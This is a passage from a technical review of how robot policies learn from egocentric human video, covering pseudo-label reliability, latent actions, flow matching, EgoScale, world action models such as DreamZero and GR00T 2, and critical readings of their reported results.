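and learns the direction that leads from noise to action. When τ is close to 1, the input is almost pure noise and the model can learn only the rough course of the movement. When τ is close to 0, it learns the details. Zhang and colleagues choose high values of τ more often for unreliable sources. On average, the labelled action makes up 40% of the mixture for a fully trusted source and 22% for one with a reliability of 0.2. They also multiply the training error by the reliability, so each example from the less trusted source counts a fifth as much.

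The method is based on the idea that heavy noise masks the difference between a correct label and a slightly wrong one. The mathematical argument for it assumes that the errors average out to zero. Jitter roughly satisfies this assumption, but the misjudged hand size in the earlier example does not, because it causes a consistent bias, which added noise cannot correct.

Their other technique uses the end of the clip. In training, a "teacher" copy of the model receives the frame that followed, while the "student" receives only a corrupted version of it and learns to match the teacher's internal representation. If the later frame shows the cap lying on the counter, the hand must have unscrewed it, even if the tracker failed to follow any of the fingers. The teacher first learns how movements relate to outcomes from robot data and carefully screened human clips. The policy doesn't need the future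 frame at deployment.

Zhang and colleagues tested both techniques on RoboCasa, using a tenth of their pretraining data and 100 robot demonstrations per task. The baseline succeeded in 52.0% of attempts. Reliability settings alone raised this to 54.3%, the teacher alone to 56.3%, and both together to 58.6%. The reliability settings made almost no difference to picking and placing, but they raised success from 47.7% to 58.0% on tasks that also involve closing a drawer, cabinet or microwave.

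At the full 30,000 hours, the complete method beat the baseline by 8.1 points in simulation and had 20.5% lower action error on real-robot recordings. Both models had the same data and training budget, so the difference comes from how they used the labels. The reliability estimates don't seem to need much precision. Setting reliability to 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8 for human video gave results between 54.0% and 54.3%, so it was enough to mark human labels as less reliable than robot labels.

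### Learning actions without hand labels

Both methods still need hand tracking. *Ego4WAM* (2026) notes that reliable labels become more costly as datasets grow, and that reconstruction failures reduce the amount of usable video. It avoids these problems by pretraining on video prediction alone. Another option is to train the policy to predict *latent actions*, which are action-like targets that software derives from the change between frames without locating the hand.

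LAPA, a method from 2025, established the basic recipe for robot policies. An *inverse model* I looks at a frame o and a later frame, and produces a compact code z for what happened between them. A *forward model* F receives only the earlier frame and the code, and has to reconstruct the later frame:

zₜ = I(oₜ, oₜ₊ₖ)

ôₜ₊ₖ = F(oₜ, zₜ)

Training reduces the difference between the reconstruction ô and the real frame. The code is too small to hold a copy of the frame, so it has to capture what changed between frames. Once every clip has these codes, a policy learns to predict them from the current image and the instruction. It then learns from a smaller set of robot demonstrations which motor commands the codes correspond to.

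This recipe does not require the change to come from the hand. Suppose the fingertips and cap fill a 40-by-40-pixel patch of a 256-by-256 image, or 2.4% of it. If the wearer turns their head slightly while unscrewing the cap, nearly every pixel changes. The forward model can reduce its error far more by learning about the head turn than about the fingers, and a small code may not have room for both. A person walking past or a flickering television can also take up space in the code.

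Head movement is especially misleading because it often accompanies the action. For example, people look at a bottle before they reach for it. A code for "the view swings left" could therefore predict the next frames quite well but be useless to a robot whose head stays fixed.

*Joint-Aligned Latent Action* (2026) introduces JALA, which drops the reconstruction of pixels. An inverse model still turns the first and last frames of a short chunk into codes z. The policy, which sees the earlier context but not the last frame, produces an internal representation h, and training pulls h and z together. Where a clip has hand labels, the policy must also predict the hand's movement from the same context. The total training error is

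L = L_hand + 0.5 ‖h − z‖₁

with the first term left out for clips that have no hand labels. A television in the background is hard to predict from the instruction "unscrew the cap", so the code has less reason to include it, and the labelled clips tie the shared representation to hands. A predictable glance at the bottle could still get into the code.

The training data combined about 1,000 hours of laboratory recordings with 1,123 hours of Ego4D. Of the 2.5 million samples from Ego4D, only about 10% had hand labels. In the comparison with LAPA, both methods used the same underlying model and the same videos:

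| Simulated test | LAPA, retrained | JALA |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, gripper tasks | 83.5% | 96.9% |
| RoboCasa, gripper tasks, human demonstrations | 27.3% | 35.4% |
| GR1, tabletop tasks with a jointed hand | 13.5% | 26.3% |

These are large gains, although JALA still fails in almost three quarters of its attempts with the jointed hand. *Joint-Aligned Latent Action* attributes them to the training objective, and argues that pixel reconstruction puts too much weight on background and camera artefacts. That is plausible, but success rates don't measure what LAPA's codes contain. Part of the gap may also come from hand labels, which JALA learns from on about two thirds of its samples and LAPA doesn't use.

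Comparing JALA's results with and without the unlabelled video shows the effect of that video more clearly. JALA scored 94.3% on LIBERO when it trained only on clips with hand labels, and 96.9% with the unlabelled clips added. On the harder GR1 tasks, the same addition raised success by more, from 20.3% to 26.3%.

The unlabelled video helped only in the form of latent actions. In a harder version of LIBERO with a single camera, the full method succeeded in 92.3% of attempts, compared with 85.8% for a variant trained on labelled clips without latent actions. In another variant, a network guessed the hand movements in the unlabelled clips from pairs of frames, and the policy trained on these guesses as if they were labels. Success fell to 77.0% even though the policy had more video to learn from, which shows that bad labels can be worse than none. The guesses came from a much simpler system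 than the tracking pipeline of Li and colleagues, so the result doesn't show that tracked labels would also reduce success.

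## Training a robot policy on human hand movements

Once software has added pseudo-labels, a clip of someone unscrewing a cap has the same form as a teleoperation recording, with an image, an instruction and a movement for each moment. A VLA can learn from both in the same way, but the clip has no readings from a robot's joints, and the human hand in it differs from the robot's.

### From an image to a movement

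Zheng and colleagues based EgoScale on the design of *GR00T N1*. A vision encoder turns the camera image into a list of vectors, and a pretrained vision-language model, the *backbone*, processes them together with the instruction. The backbone's output φ summarises the scene and the task. Another network, the *action expert*, takes φ and the robot's joint readings q and outputs the movement. *π0* (2024) already had this two-part layout, and *Rho* (2026) still uses it.

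The action expert predicts a chunk of movements at once, so the robot can keep moving while the model computes the next chunk. *EgoVLA* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) predicts 30 steps at a time, which cover one second. *Scalable Vision-Language-Action Model Pretraining for Robotic Manipulation with Real-Life Human Activity Videos* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes each step with 102 numbers. For each hand, three numbers give the wrist's change in position, three give its change in rotation and 45 give the angles of the finger joints.

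The simplest way to train such a model is to have it predict the chunk directly and penalise the distance from the label, as Yang and colleagues do. This can fail when a task can be done well in several ways. If half the people in the videos approach a bottle from the left and half from the right, the prediction with the lowest squared error is the average, which sends the hand straight into the bottle. Flow matching avoids this by training the model to turn random noise into one plausible chunk.

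### One training step

Training starts from the same mixture of label and noise that Zhang and colleagues use, written here for a whole labelled chunk A, random noise ε and a noise level τ between 0 and 1:

x = (1 − τ)A + τε

The action expert v receives the mixture x, the value of τ, the scene summary φ and the joint readings q. It has to predict the direction from the noise to the labelled movement, A − ε. The training error is the average, over many clips and random draws, of

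L = ‖v(x, τ, φ, q) − (A − ε)‖²

Suppose one number in the label is a wrist movement of 8 cm, stored as 0.8. The computer draws the noise value −0.4 and sets τ to 0.75, so the mixture is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × (−0.4) = −0.1. The correct direction is 0.8 − (−0.4) = 1.2. If the action expert predicts 0.9, the squared error for this number is 0.09. To complete one training step, the computer adds up these errors over the whole chunk and thousands of examples, then changes the model's weights slightly to reduce the total.

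There is no label when the robot runs, so the model starts from pure noise and takes K small steps:

x ← x + v(x, τ, φ, q)/K

After each step, τ falls by 1/K. With four steps and a correct prediction of 1.2 each time, the value in the example rises from −0.4 to −0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. *Being-H0.5* (2026), from the BeingBeyond team, uses fewer than ten steps because each step delays the robot.

At the start, x contains no information about the movement, so the model predicts a direction towards the average of the possible movements. As x begins to resemble an approach from the left, the predicted direction shifts further towards approaches from the left. A different random start can lead to an approach from the right. Being able to produce either approach should be particularly useful for human video, in which thousands of people do similar tasks in their own ways.

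τ runs from 1 for noise down to 0 for the finished movement here and in *Δ Flow Matching for Robot Foundation Models* (2026), but from 0 up to 1 in *ACG* (2025) and *Being-H0.5*. Li, Deng and colleagues use diffusion, a closely related method in which the model predicts the noise itself. If only one hand has a label, they set the other hand's numbers to zero and leave them out of the error.

### Missing joint readings and different hands

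The action expert takes joint readings q as input, but a person in a video has none. For human clips, Zheng and colleagues fill that position with a *placeholder token*, a list of numbers that training adjusts along with the rest of the model, so the model can learn to treat it as "no reading available". Zeros would be more ambiguous, since zero can be a real joint angle. But with the placeholder, the model can't learn to use joint readings from human clips and has to learn that later from robot data. Yang and colleagues, and Li, Deng and colleagues, instead supply the person's current hand pose, which resembles a robot's state more closely but includes any errors in the hand tracking.

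Different robot hands also need different numbers of outputs, so one may need 22 joint angles and another 7. Zheng and colleagues handle this with *adapters*, small networks before and after the action expert. The input adapter converts either set of angles into a vector of the same length, and the output adapter converts the action expert's output into commands for that hand. In *GR00T N1*, the input adapter for actions also receives the noise level τ.

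The wrist movement and everything between the adapters are shared, so a reach learned from human video uses the same weights and the same output on every robot.

### EgoScale's three stages

EgoScale applies this procedure three times, with less data at each stage and data closer to the robot's final task.

| Stage | Data | Training steps and examples per step | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
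| Human pretraining | 20,854 hours of human video | 100,000 steps of 8,192 | Nothing |
| Mid-training | 344 tabletop tasks, about 50 hours of human and 4 hours of robot recordings | 50,000 steps of 2,048 | Vision-language backbone |
| Post-training | 100 robot demonstrations per task, but 20 for rolling a shirt | 10,000 steps of 512 | Vision encoder, if the model had mid-training |

The pretraining video covers 9,869 scenes and 6,015 tasks. Shops and consumer goods make up a fifth of the video and homes about a tenth. Pretraining ran on 256 NVIDIA GB200 chips, more than most university laboratories have access to.

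For mid-training, people and a teleoperated robot performed the same tasks, with about 30 human and 5 robot recordings of each task. Both used a head camera and two wrist cameras in matching positions. The recordings therefore show similar scenes with either a human or a robot hand, and the model can learn from them how the movements correspond.

Training repeats the small dataset far more than the large one. At 30 frames a second, pretraining draws about one example for every three frames of video. If the mid-training recordings have the same frame rate, that stage draws about 18 examples per frame. This much repetition could overwrite what the model learned from the varied human video, but Zheng and colleagues say that keeping the backbone fixed helps preserve it.

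### Results on five tasks

The main test used a Galaxea R1 Pro, a wheeled humanoid with two 22-DoF hands. It had to:

- roll up a T-shirt and put it in a basket
- separate one card from a tight stack and put it in the holder for its colour
- take tongs from a toolbox and move a piece of fruit with them
- unscrew the caps of four different bottles
- draw liquid from one tube with a syringe, inject it into another and throw the syringe away

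Zheng and colleagues compared four versions of the model: one with no pretraining, one with only mid-training, one with only human pretraining, and one with both. They then trained each version on the same robot demonstrations with two random seeds, and generally ran ten trials per trained policy. For the bottles, the main text lists 16 trials, but the appendix lists 12.

The version with both stages had an average success rate 54% higher than the version with neither. Human pretraining alone raised the average completion score by over 55%. Both figures are most likely percentage points. The human-pretrained model scored 0.71, so a relative gain of 55% would mean the model without human pretraining scored about 0.46. But a model pretrained on just 1,000 hours of human video scored only 0.30, and that pretraining is unlikely to have lowered the score so much.

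A gap of 54 points is far too large to be chance, because each version had over 100 trials across the five tasks. Each version had only about 20 trials per task, so a difference of 10 or 20 points on a single task means little. The completion score also includes partial credit for failed attempts. For example, a robot that fills the syringe but never finds the other tube gets 0.4.

On most tasks, the model pretrained only on 20,854 hours of varied human video beat the model mid-trained only on 54 hours of carefully matched recordings. This is stronger evidence for human video than the 54% figure, because the mid-trained model had already been trained on data from this robot in similar scenes. The comparison doesn't show whether that much human video is better than a large robot dataset.

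Zheng and colleagues also tested a Unitree G1, a humanoid with shorter arms and three-fingered hands with 7 degrees of freedom each. It had to put a pen in a bin and place three plates in a dish rack, passing each plate from one hand to the other. A separate controller kept it balanced. Pretraining on human data raised the success rate by more than 30 percentage points on both tasks, compared with a model trained only on the same G1 data.

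This result is useful because pretraining used joint angles for a 22-DoF hand, which the G1 doesn't have. The model must have learned something that carries over, perhaps how to approach an object and when to close the hand. However, mid-training included recordings from the G1, so this was not a test on an unfamiliar robot.

### One robot demonstration and 100 human ones

In EgoScale's best-known result, a policy learned to fold a shirt from a single robot demonstration. It scored 0.88 on shirt folding and 0.55 on unscrewing water bottles, while versions without human pretraining or without mid-training failed.

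The policy also trained on 100 human demonstrations of folding the shirt and 100 for each of the three bottles, all recorded to match the robot's set-up. The test is therefore one-shot only in its use of robot data. That is still a real saving. If the human demonstrations were about 17 seconds long, the average in the mid-training data, 100 of them would take about half an hour to record, without a robot.

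Neither task appeared in the mid-training data, but the policy had been trained on similar ones. On their project page, Zheng and colleagues pair towel folding in mid-training with shirt folding in the test, and folding clothes is among the most common activities in the pretraining video. The policy probably adapted a movement it had learned to a new object. Zheng and colleagues also suggest this when they credit shared motions for the result.

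The paper reports 0.88 and 0.55 as success rates, but 0.88 is more likely an average completion score. Ten or twenty trials can't produce a success rate of 88%, and the appendix describes a partial-credit score for both tasks. A shirt with both sleeves folded gets 0.8 even if the robot never makes the last fold. Zheng and colleagues report incomplete folds and an unstable grip once the cap was off as typical failures. The robot may therefore have left many shirts partly folded and still averaged 0.88.

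### What to predict for the fingers

Zheng and colleagues pretrained models on three descriptions of the human hand. One included only the wrist. Another gave the position and orientation of each fingertip, which a small network converted into joint angles for the robot. The standard version used 22 joint angles computed by retargeting before training.

The wrist-only model did poorly on every task. It often held tools too weakly or closed its hand too early, so the object slipped or the robot missed it. Robot demonstrations alone evidently didn't teach it good finger control. *ACE-Ego-0* gave human grip labels almost no weight and still improved, but its robots had simple grippers, and finger labels matter much more when there are 22 joints to control.

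The fingertip model did better on some tasks and badly on others. A small error in a fingertip's position can produce implausible joint angles, and the hand then loses its grip on a card or bottle. Joint angles gave the most consistent results.

But these targets had an advantage because they described the same hand the robot used in the test. A developer who doesn't yet know which hand the robot will have might still prefer fingertip positions, as in *EgoStudy*.

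### Human data first, or both together

A developer can train on human video first and robot data afterwards, as with EgoVLA and VITRA (the model by Li, Deng and colleagues), or mix the two from the start, as with Being-H0.5.

EgoVLA is unusual in converting the robot's data into human hand poses. During fine-tuning, software finds the human hand pose whose fingertips best match the robot's, so the model always predicts human hand poses. A small network turns these predictions into commands for the robot hand. Yang and colleagues tested a simulated humanoid on five long tasks, such as sorting cans. It succeeded in 46% of attempts with pretraining on human video and 27% without it.

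Without any robot data, EgoVLA failed every attempt, even at tasks that appeared in the human video. With 100 robot demonstrations per task, it succeeded in 46% of attempts at the long tasks, compared with 27% for the model without human pretraining. With 50 demonstrations per task, EgoVLA's success rate fell to 7%, so in this test human video made robot demonstrations more useful but couldn't replace half of them.

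VITRA learns from unscripted video, mostly from Ego4D. Li, Deng and colleagues split the footage where the hand slows down, since people tend to slow down between actions. This gave them a million short clips without manual labelling. They pretrained the model on these clips, then fine-tuned it on 1,200 teleoperated recordings for a robot with 12-DoF hands. In tests with unfamiliar objects and backgrounds, it averaged 64.6%, compared with 10.9% for the same model without pretraining.

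Li, Deng and colleagues also compared human video with robot data for pretraining, which EgoScale did not do. After pretraining on Open X-Embodiment, a large collection of robot recordings, the model averaged 7.8% in the same tests. Each average comes from 64 attempts, so the advantage of human video is clear for this robot. But the robot recordings came from grippers, while the test robot had fingers, so human video might have a much smaller advantage on a gripper.

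*Being-H0.5* mixes about 16,000 hours of human video with 14,000 hours of robot data from 30 kinds of robot, and adds image and text data so that the model keeps its general knowledge. It argues that separate adapters waste capacity and stop robots from learning from each other, so it replaces them with a single list of numbers in which each position has a fixed physical meaning. A human wrist and a robot wrist use the same positions, and a robot without fingers leaves the finger positions at zero. EgoScale also shares wrist movements, so the two designs differ mainly in how they treat the fingers.

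The benefit was smaller than in the other studies. With five demonstrations per task in the LIBERO simulator, success rose from 77.2% without this pretraining to 81.8% with it when each group of tasks had its own model. When one model learned all the groups, success rose only from 84.1% to 85.1%. Some of these gains may come from the robot data, because the test added human and robot data together.

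The results don't show which order is better, since the models differ in their robots, tasks and data. But mixing on this scale takes far more robot data than training on human video first. It requires thousands of hours, a large share of the roughly 20,000 that Ma and colleagues count in public collections. EgoScale shows that a developer can combine the approaches by adding about 54 hours of matched recordings, only 4 of them from a robot, before the final stage.

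## Training models to predict what happens next in the video

The policies described so far can learn from a clip only after software has estimated how the hand moved. A model that learns to predict the video doesn't need that step. If it is given the first two seconds of someone unscrewing a cap and has to predict the third, the recording already contains the correct answer, even if the hand tracker failed. Yuan and colleagues kept only 10% of their raw human video after preparing it for action labels. A developer who trains only on video prediction could keep much more.

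With o for the camera frames and g for a caption or instruction, the model learns

p(oₜ₊₁, …, oₜ₊ₖ | o≤ₜ, g)

which is the probability of each possible continuation, given what the camera has shown so far. To predict well, the model has to learn some regularities about objects. Caps turn before they come off, for example, and a full cup spills when it tips over. These facts are the same whether the hand belongs to a person or a robot.

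However, this model learns what people usually do next, while a robot needs to know what would follow from a movement it could make. That requires a different probability, with the movements a among the inputs:

p(oₜ₊₁, …, oₜ₊ₖ | o≤ₜ, aₜ, …, aₜ₊ₖ₋₁)

So the developer still needs some record of movements, though it can be much smaller than the video collection.

### Predicting the result of a particular movement

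Meta trained V-JEPA 2, released in 2025, to predict hidden parts of clips from more than a million hours of web video without action labels. A second network then learned from under 62 hours of DROID robot recordings how a scene changes when a robot arm moves in a given way. The web video came from all kinds of viewpoints, so V-JEPA 2 is evidence for learning by prediction in general more than for training on egocentric video.

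PEVA, a 2025 model from researchers at Berkeley and Meta, was trained on data from people who wore camera glasses and a motion-capture suit that measured their movements. Each movement consists of 48 numbers, three for the displacement of the body and three angles for each of 15 upper-body joints. Given a view from the glasses and a movement such as raising the right arm, PEVA generates what the glasses would show next. PEVA receives head turns as part of its input, whereas in a latent action code they can displace information about the hand. But a motion-capture suit is much less convenient than a headlamp camera, and the 48 numbers don't include finger movements.

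DreamDojo, NVIDIA's world model, is pretrained on 44,000 hours of egocentric video. Latent actions take the place of motor commands during pretraining, so the model can use any first-person clip, even if the person filming wore no sensors. Developers then post-train it on a specific robot to teach it what that robot's real commands do. According to The Decoder, Jim Fan describes this as separating how the world behaves from how a particular robot moves.

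According to NVIDIA's project documentation, as quoted by VentureBeat, the video is 15 times as long as the largest earlier dataset for world models, with 96 times as many skills and 2,000 times as many scenes. That would put the earlier dataset at about 2,900 hours, roughly the size of AgiBot World. The increase in scenes probably matters more than the increase in hours, since most robot recordings come from a few rooms.

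### Planning with a world model

A world model that accepts movements as input can help a robot choose them. V-JEPA 2 does this in a loop:

1. The computer proposes several hundred random movements.
2. The model predicts the result of each one.
3. The computer compares each predicted result with a picture of the goal.
4. It proposes new movements close to the best ones and repeats the comparison several times.
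5. The robot carries out the best movement, takes a new picture and starts again.

The computer is looking for the movements a that minimise

‖ẑ(a) − z_goal‖₁

where ẑ(a) is the model's predicted summary of the scene after those movements and z_goal is its summary of the goal picture. If the computer plans several movements ahead, the robot still carries out only the first before planning again.

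Suppose a gripper has to move 12 cm to the right to reach a cup. The first proposed moves are −10, 0, 5 and 15 cm, and the model predicts that they will leave the gripper 22, 12, 7 and 3 cm from the goal. The best two moves, 5 and 15 cm, average 10 cm, so the next proposals might be 8, 10 and 13 cm. Of these, 13 cm is best, with a predicted distance of 1 cm from the goal. The robot can use the next picture to correct the small error that remains.

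Meta tested V-JEPA 2 on Franka arms in two laboratories that were not in its training data. The arms picked up and placed a cup in 80% of attempts and a box in 65%. But the model needed pictures of intermediate stages as well as the final goal, and the researchers had to try different camera positions until one worked. Planning each movement took about 16 seconds. With NVIDIA's Cosmos, which generates images, it took about four minutes, even though Cosmos evaluated far fewer candidate movements.

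PEVA's planning is at an earlier stage. It ranks possible arm movements by how closely the last image generated for each one resembles a goal image, but no robot carries out the top-ranked movements.

DreamDojo also supports planning. A fast version generates 10 frames a second, so predicting one second ahead for 800 proposals, one after another, would take over 13 minutes. Planning in generated video therefore requires either running many processors in parallel or using a policy that supplies a few good proposals.

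### Predicting the video and the movement together

A WAM avoids the search by producing the movement itself. NVIDIA's *Pretrained to Imagine, Fine-Tuned to Act* defines a WAM as a system built on a model that has learned from video how scenes change, whereas a VLA is built on one that has learned to relate images to language. In the most direct version, *joint prediction*, a single model takes the current view and the instruction and outputs both the next frames and the next chunk of movements.

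The rules of probability show what human video can contribute to such a model. With o′ for the future frames, a for the movements, o for the current view and g for the instruction,

p(o′, a | o, g) = p(o′ | o, g) × p(a | o, o′, g)

The first factor describes what should happen next, and a model can learn about it from any video. The second, known as *inverse dynamics*, covers which movements would make that happen. Learning it requires action labels but is easier than learning control from scratch. For example, once the model has predicted that the cup will be 5 cm higher in half a second, only a few movements would achieve that.

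The division is less clear in practice because human video shows human hands, while a robot needs to predict future scenes that contain its own gripper. Developers still use robot recordings to connect the two.

A WAM can learn both parts at once by extending the flow matching that trains EgoScale's action expert. Let V be the real future video in compressed form and A the labelled movements. The computer mixes V with random noise ε_V and A with random noise ε_A, and the model predicts a direction for each, v_V and v_A. The joint training error is then

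L = ‖v_V − (V − ε_V)‖² + λm‖v_A − (A − ε_A)‖²

Here m is 1 for a clip with action labels and 0 for a clip without them. An unlabelled clip of someone unscrewing a cap contributes only a video error, but reducing that error changes weights that also help produce the movements. λ sets how much the movement error counts. Without it, the video error could dominate the total, because the video contains many more numbers than the movements.

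Compressing the video greatly reduces computation, but it affects what the model can learn about small objects. According to *Pretrained to Imagine, Fine-Tuned to Act*, the video model Wan 2.1 reduces each block of 8 by 8 pixels to one position, and a version of Wan 2.2 reduces each block of 16 by 16. The fingertips and cap that filled a 40-by-40-pixel patch in the earlier example would cover about 5 by 5 positions in Wan 2.1 and 2.5 by 2.5 in that version of Wan 2.2. Each position holds several numbers, so some finer detail survives.

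A comparison by NVIDIA shows how much the starting model matters. The company trained two policies on DROID with the same recipe, data and computing power. One started from a basic version of Cosmos 3 and the other from a version that had also trained on movement data from several domains. On RoboLab, a simulated test, the first succeeded in 28.1% of attempts and the second in 36.8%. The difference NVIDIA describes between the two policies is in their earlier training, so the result supports pretraining on movement data. It provides little evidence about the architecture, although NVIDIA calls it clear evidence that the improvement comes from the architecture.

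### Whether the robot has to generate the video

Generating video is slow, and a robot that pauses for several seconds before each movement is of little use. DreamZero, a 14-billion-parameter WAM that NVIDIA researchers described in February 2026, still generates the future frames. After extensive optimisation, it can control a robot at about seven predictions a second. Once the robot has carried out a chunk of movements, real camera frames replace the predicted ones in the model's memory, so errors in the generated video don't build up. In robot tests on new tasks and in new surroundings, DreamZero did more than twice as well as leading VLAs.

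That doesn't show that the benefit comes from generating the video. Fast-WAM, a method published a month later, still trains the model to reduce its error in predicting video, but the model outputs the robot's movements without generating any future frames. It did about as well as otherwise similar versions that generated future frames first. Removing the video error from training hurt performance much more than skipping that generation step. In these tests, most of the benefit came from what the model learned by predicting video during training.

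The two results may be compatible. Fast-WAM's simulated tests, on LIBERO and RoboTwin, use tasks close to the training data, where a policy can go almost directly from what it sees to a movement. DreamZero's main claim concerns unfamiliar tasks, where working out the intended result first could matter more. Comparing both designs on unfamiliar tasks would be more informative than either set of tests alone.

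NVIDIA's *What Is a World Action Model?* describes a compromise in which the system predicts a compressed representation of the intended change and derives the robot's commands from it, without generating full images. Developers therefore can't watch the model's prediction as video, which can make it harder to work out why a robot failed.

### Whether pixels are the right target

A model that predicts pixels uses much of its capacity on details that don't matter to the robot. It has to reproduce the wood grain of the table and the reflections on the kettle, while the cap, which does matter, fills perhaps 2% of the image.

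V-JEPA 2 instead uses an encoder to summarize the video as vectors, and the model has to predict the vectors for the missing part. The encoder can leave out details that nobody could predict, such as the exact movement of leaves outside a window. JALA, which dropped pixel reconstruction, did better than LAPA. This suggests that avoiding pixel prediction helps, although JALA's hand labels may explain part of the gain.

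If the encoder summarized every frame with the same vectors, the model could predict them perfectly without learning anything. V-JEPA 2 prevents this by taking its targets from a second copy of the encoder, whose weights slowly track those of the first and aren't updated directly from the prediction error.

An encoder can also discard details that a task needs. A lid that sits a millimetre too high makes almost no difference to most predictions, so the encoder may summarise it the same way as a closed lid. The pixels would still contain the difference if the camera captured it. V-JEPA 2's much faster planning is a strong practical argument for predicting summaries instead of pixels, but placing a cup doesn't test whether the summaries keep enough detail for finer work.

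### GR00T 2

NVIDIA built GR00T 2 on Cosmos (Docca, *Practice Makes Precise*, 2026) and based its design on the DreamZero research. The model receives the latest camera frames, an instruction and the robot's state. A single network then generates the next frames and the robot's movements together, according to 易's *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？* (2026). Small modules for each robot turn this shared output into motor commands, so the same model can control arms with grippers, jointed hands and humanoids.

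Most of the training data show people, not robots:

| Training data | Hours | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Head-camera video of people at work | 402,730 | 92.3% |
| People using handheld grippers | 10,184 | 2.3% |
| Teleoperated robots | 23,500 | 5.4% |

The handheld grippers have the same two-finger shape as many robot grippers, which narrows the embodiment gap. The robot data are a small share of the total, but at 23,500 hours they exceed the roughly 20,000 hours that Ma and colleagues estimate for all public teleoperation data. GR00T 2 therefore doesn't test what egocentric video achieves when robot data are scarce.

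#### The 50-task test

NVIDIA tested the model on 50 tasks that the target robot had not performed before. With no demonstrations, the model succeeded in 40% of attempts on average. One demonstration per task raised this to 71%, and five raised it to 95%. The five demonstrations came to less than three minutes of robot data per task, and the extra training took about 30 minutes on one desktop graphics card.

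These results are impressive for so little data, and the cost is low enough for a small workshop. But the tasks must have been short, since five demonstrations in three minutes average at most 36 seconds each. "No demonstrations" also means only that there were none on the robot being tested. The pretraining data may include people or other robots performing similar tasks.

The choice of tasks is a bigger problem. Infobae, citing TechRepublic, reports that NVIDIA picked the 50 tasks from those on which the model had already passed 80% after five demonstrations, which partly guaranteed a high average. If NVIDIA had tried 100 tasks, for example, and the 50 it left out averaged 40%, the average over all 100 would be 67.5%, not 95%. The number of rejected tasks would show how much this selection raised the average.

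The selection also affects the other two figures, but less directly. Tasks that a robot masters after five demonstrations are probably also easier than average without any. But the selection rule didn't require the model to succeed without demonstrations, so the 40% success rate without them is the more informative result. The model completed 40 of the tasks at least once and never completed the other ten. If each task had the same number of attempts, the success rate on those 40 was 50%.

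#### Results with a reasoning system

Some of the highest figures come from GR00T 2 working with a separate reasoning model. The reasoning model divides a long job into steps, checks progress and decides what to do next, while GR00T 2 performs the movements. *Nvidia научила роботов перенимать навыки у людей* gives results for assembling a toy aeroplane, a tractor and a car from scattered parts:

| System | Successes in 100 attempts, by toy |
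|---|---|
| GR00T 2 with the reasoning model | 97–98 |
| The same GR00T 2 model alone | 71–84 |
| A policy with only the initial fine-tuning | 23–69 |

The reasoning model therefore raised the success rate by roughly 13 to 27 percentage points. Failures fell from 16 to 29 in 100 without it to two or three with it, so a factory would need occasional repairs rather than constant supervision. The combined system also plugged five network cables into a switch in 19 of 20 attempts, and five chargers into sockets in all 20.

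The reasoning model can also mark on the image where the robot should grasp an object and where it should put it down. On short tasks that involved moving objects, these marks raised the success rate from 40% to 92% on YAM, a robot arm with a gripper, and from 30% to 70% on Dexter, which has two jointed hands. Without the marks, the policy could evidently make many of these movements but often chose the wrong object or place. None of this improvement came from the egocentric video.

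The help makes the robot slower. While sorting rubbish, it waited more than seven seconds on average between decisions. General-purpose models are also slow when they control robots directly. 易 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 74.8% on RoboLab-120 but needed 18.56 seconds for each output. That is too slow for a robot to react when a cup starts to slip. GR00T 2 Turbo, a smaller version that runs inside a humanoid, predicts its next movements in 124 milliseconds, about 150 times faster than Astra.

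#### Failures and release

With Turbo, a humanoid served popcorn in all 48 trials, though that result is still compatible with a true failure rate of about 6%. It cleared a table in 93% of attempts but succeeded in fewer than half when it had to wipe up liquid with a towel under its foot. NVIDIA's researchers also admit that GR00T 2, which doesn't use touch sensing, sometimes misses small errors such as a screw that is only half turned.

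Foxconn is applying the model to server manufacturing, while Siemens and the laundry-robot company Nexuni are still evaluating or testing it. This shows industrial interest, but without failure rates from those sites, we can't tell whether the model is reliable enough for daily use.

Fan promised to release the weights as open source in December 2026. On 18 November, Maldonado (2026) noted in *Nvidia abre el software de GR00T 2 para robots en diciembre* that the weights still had no licence. NVIDIA listed GR00T 2 among its open models in a press release on 1 December, but it had also called the model open in November, before releasing the weights, so the label does not confirm that anyone can download them. Until the weights are available, outside groups cannot repeat the 50-task test with tasks of their own choosing.

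### Practising and testing in generated video

Developers can also use predicted video to train another policy. In NVIDIA's DreamGen, a video model takes a picture of a robot and an instruction, then generates a clip of the robot following the instruction. Software estimates the robot's movements from the generated frames, using inverse dynamics or latent actions, and the policy trains on the clips and estimated movements as if they had been recorded through teleoperation.

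GR00T N1.5, a 2025 model trained on generated video clips, succeeded in 38.3% of attempts on 12 tasks with new verbs, compared with 13.1% for GR00T N1. NVIDIA had collected no teleoperation data for these tasks, but it acknowledges that calling the result zero-shot is debatable because the model trained explicitly on generated versions of the same tasks. N1.5 also differed from N1 in other ways, so the generated clips may account for only part of the gain.

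Human video can improve this method by teaching the video model what a wider range of actions looks like. NVIDIA also offers a workflow that turns human video into robot demonstrations inside a simulator. The simulator's physics engine calculates what happens to the objects, which rules out some errors that a video model can make.

World models can also be used to test policies. The policy outputs a movement, the world model generates the next view, and the policy responds to that view as if it came from a camera. Nobody has to reset the table between attempts. DreamDojo supports this kind of testing and lets a person steer the simulated robot in virtual reality.

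NVIDIA's test of GR00T 2 with different amounts of human video gives some idea of how far results from a video simulation can be trusted. The model trained without human video scored 64% in the simulation and 50% on the real robot. The model trained with all of the human video scored 77% in the simulation and 70% on the robot. The simulation ranked the two models correctly but overestimated both. The real-robot figures are average progress, not success rates, so if the simulated figures are success rates, the simulation overestimated performance by even more. A developer could use the simulation to choose which policy to try on a robot, but not to decide whether that policy is ready for a customer.

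### How convincing video can be physically wrong

A video model can predict nearly every pixel correctly and still get the outcome of the task wrong. Suppose a finger misses the cup by a gap that covers 10 by 10 pixels in a 256-by-256 image. If the model fills the gap, it gets only about 0.15% of the pixels wrong, but it predicts a grasp that didn't happen.

Distance is hard to judge from single-camera video, so a model can also generate a reach that looks correct but leaves the robot's hand a few centimetres short of the cup. NVIDIA lists this as an open problem for WAMs and suggests adding depth sensors or paired cameras.

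Training video also contains too few failures. People who film their work usually know how to do it, and data companies may ask them to redo a bad recording. If a cup rises in nearly every clip where a hand closes around it, the model will tend to predict that it rises even when the robot's grip is too loose. Recordings of robots dropping things help correct this, even though they make poor demonstrations.

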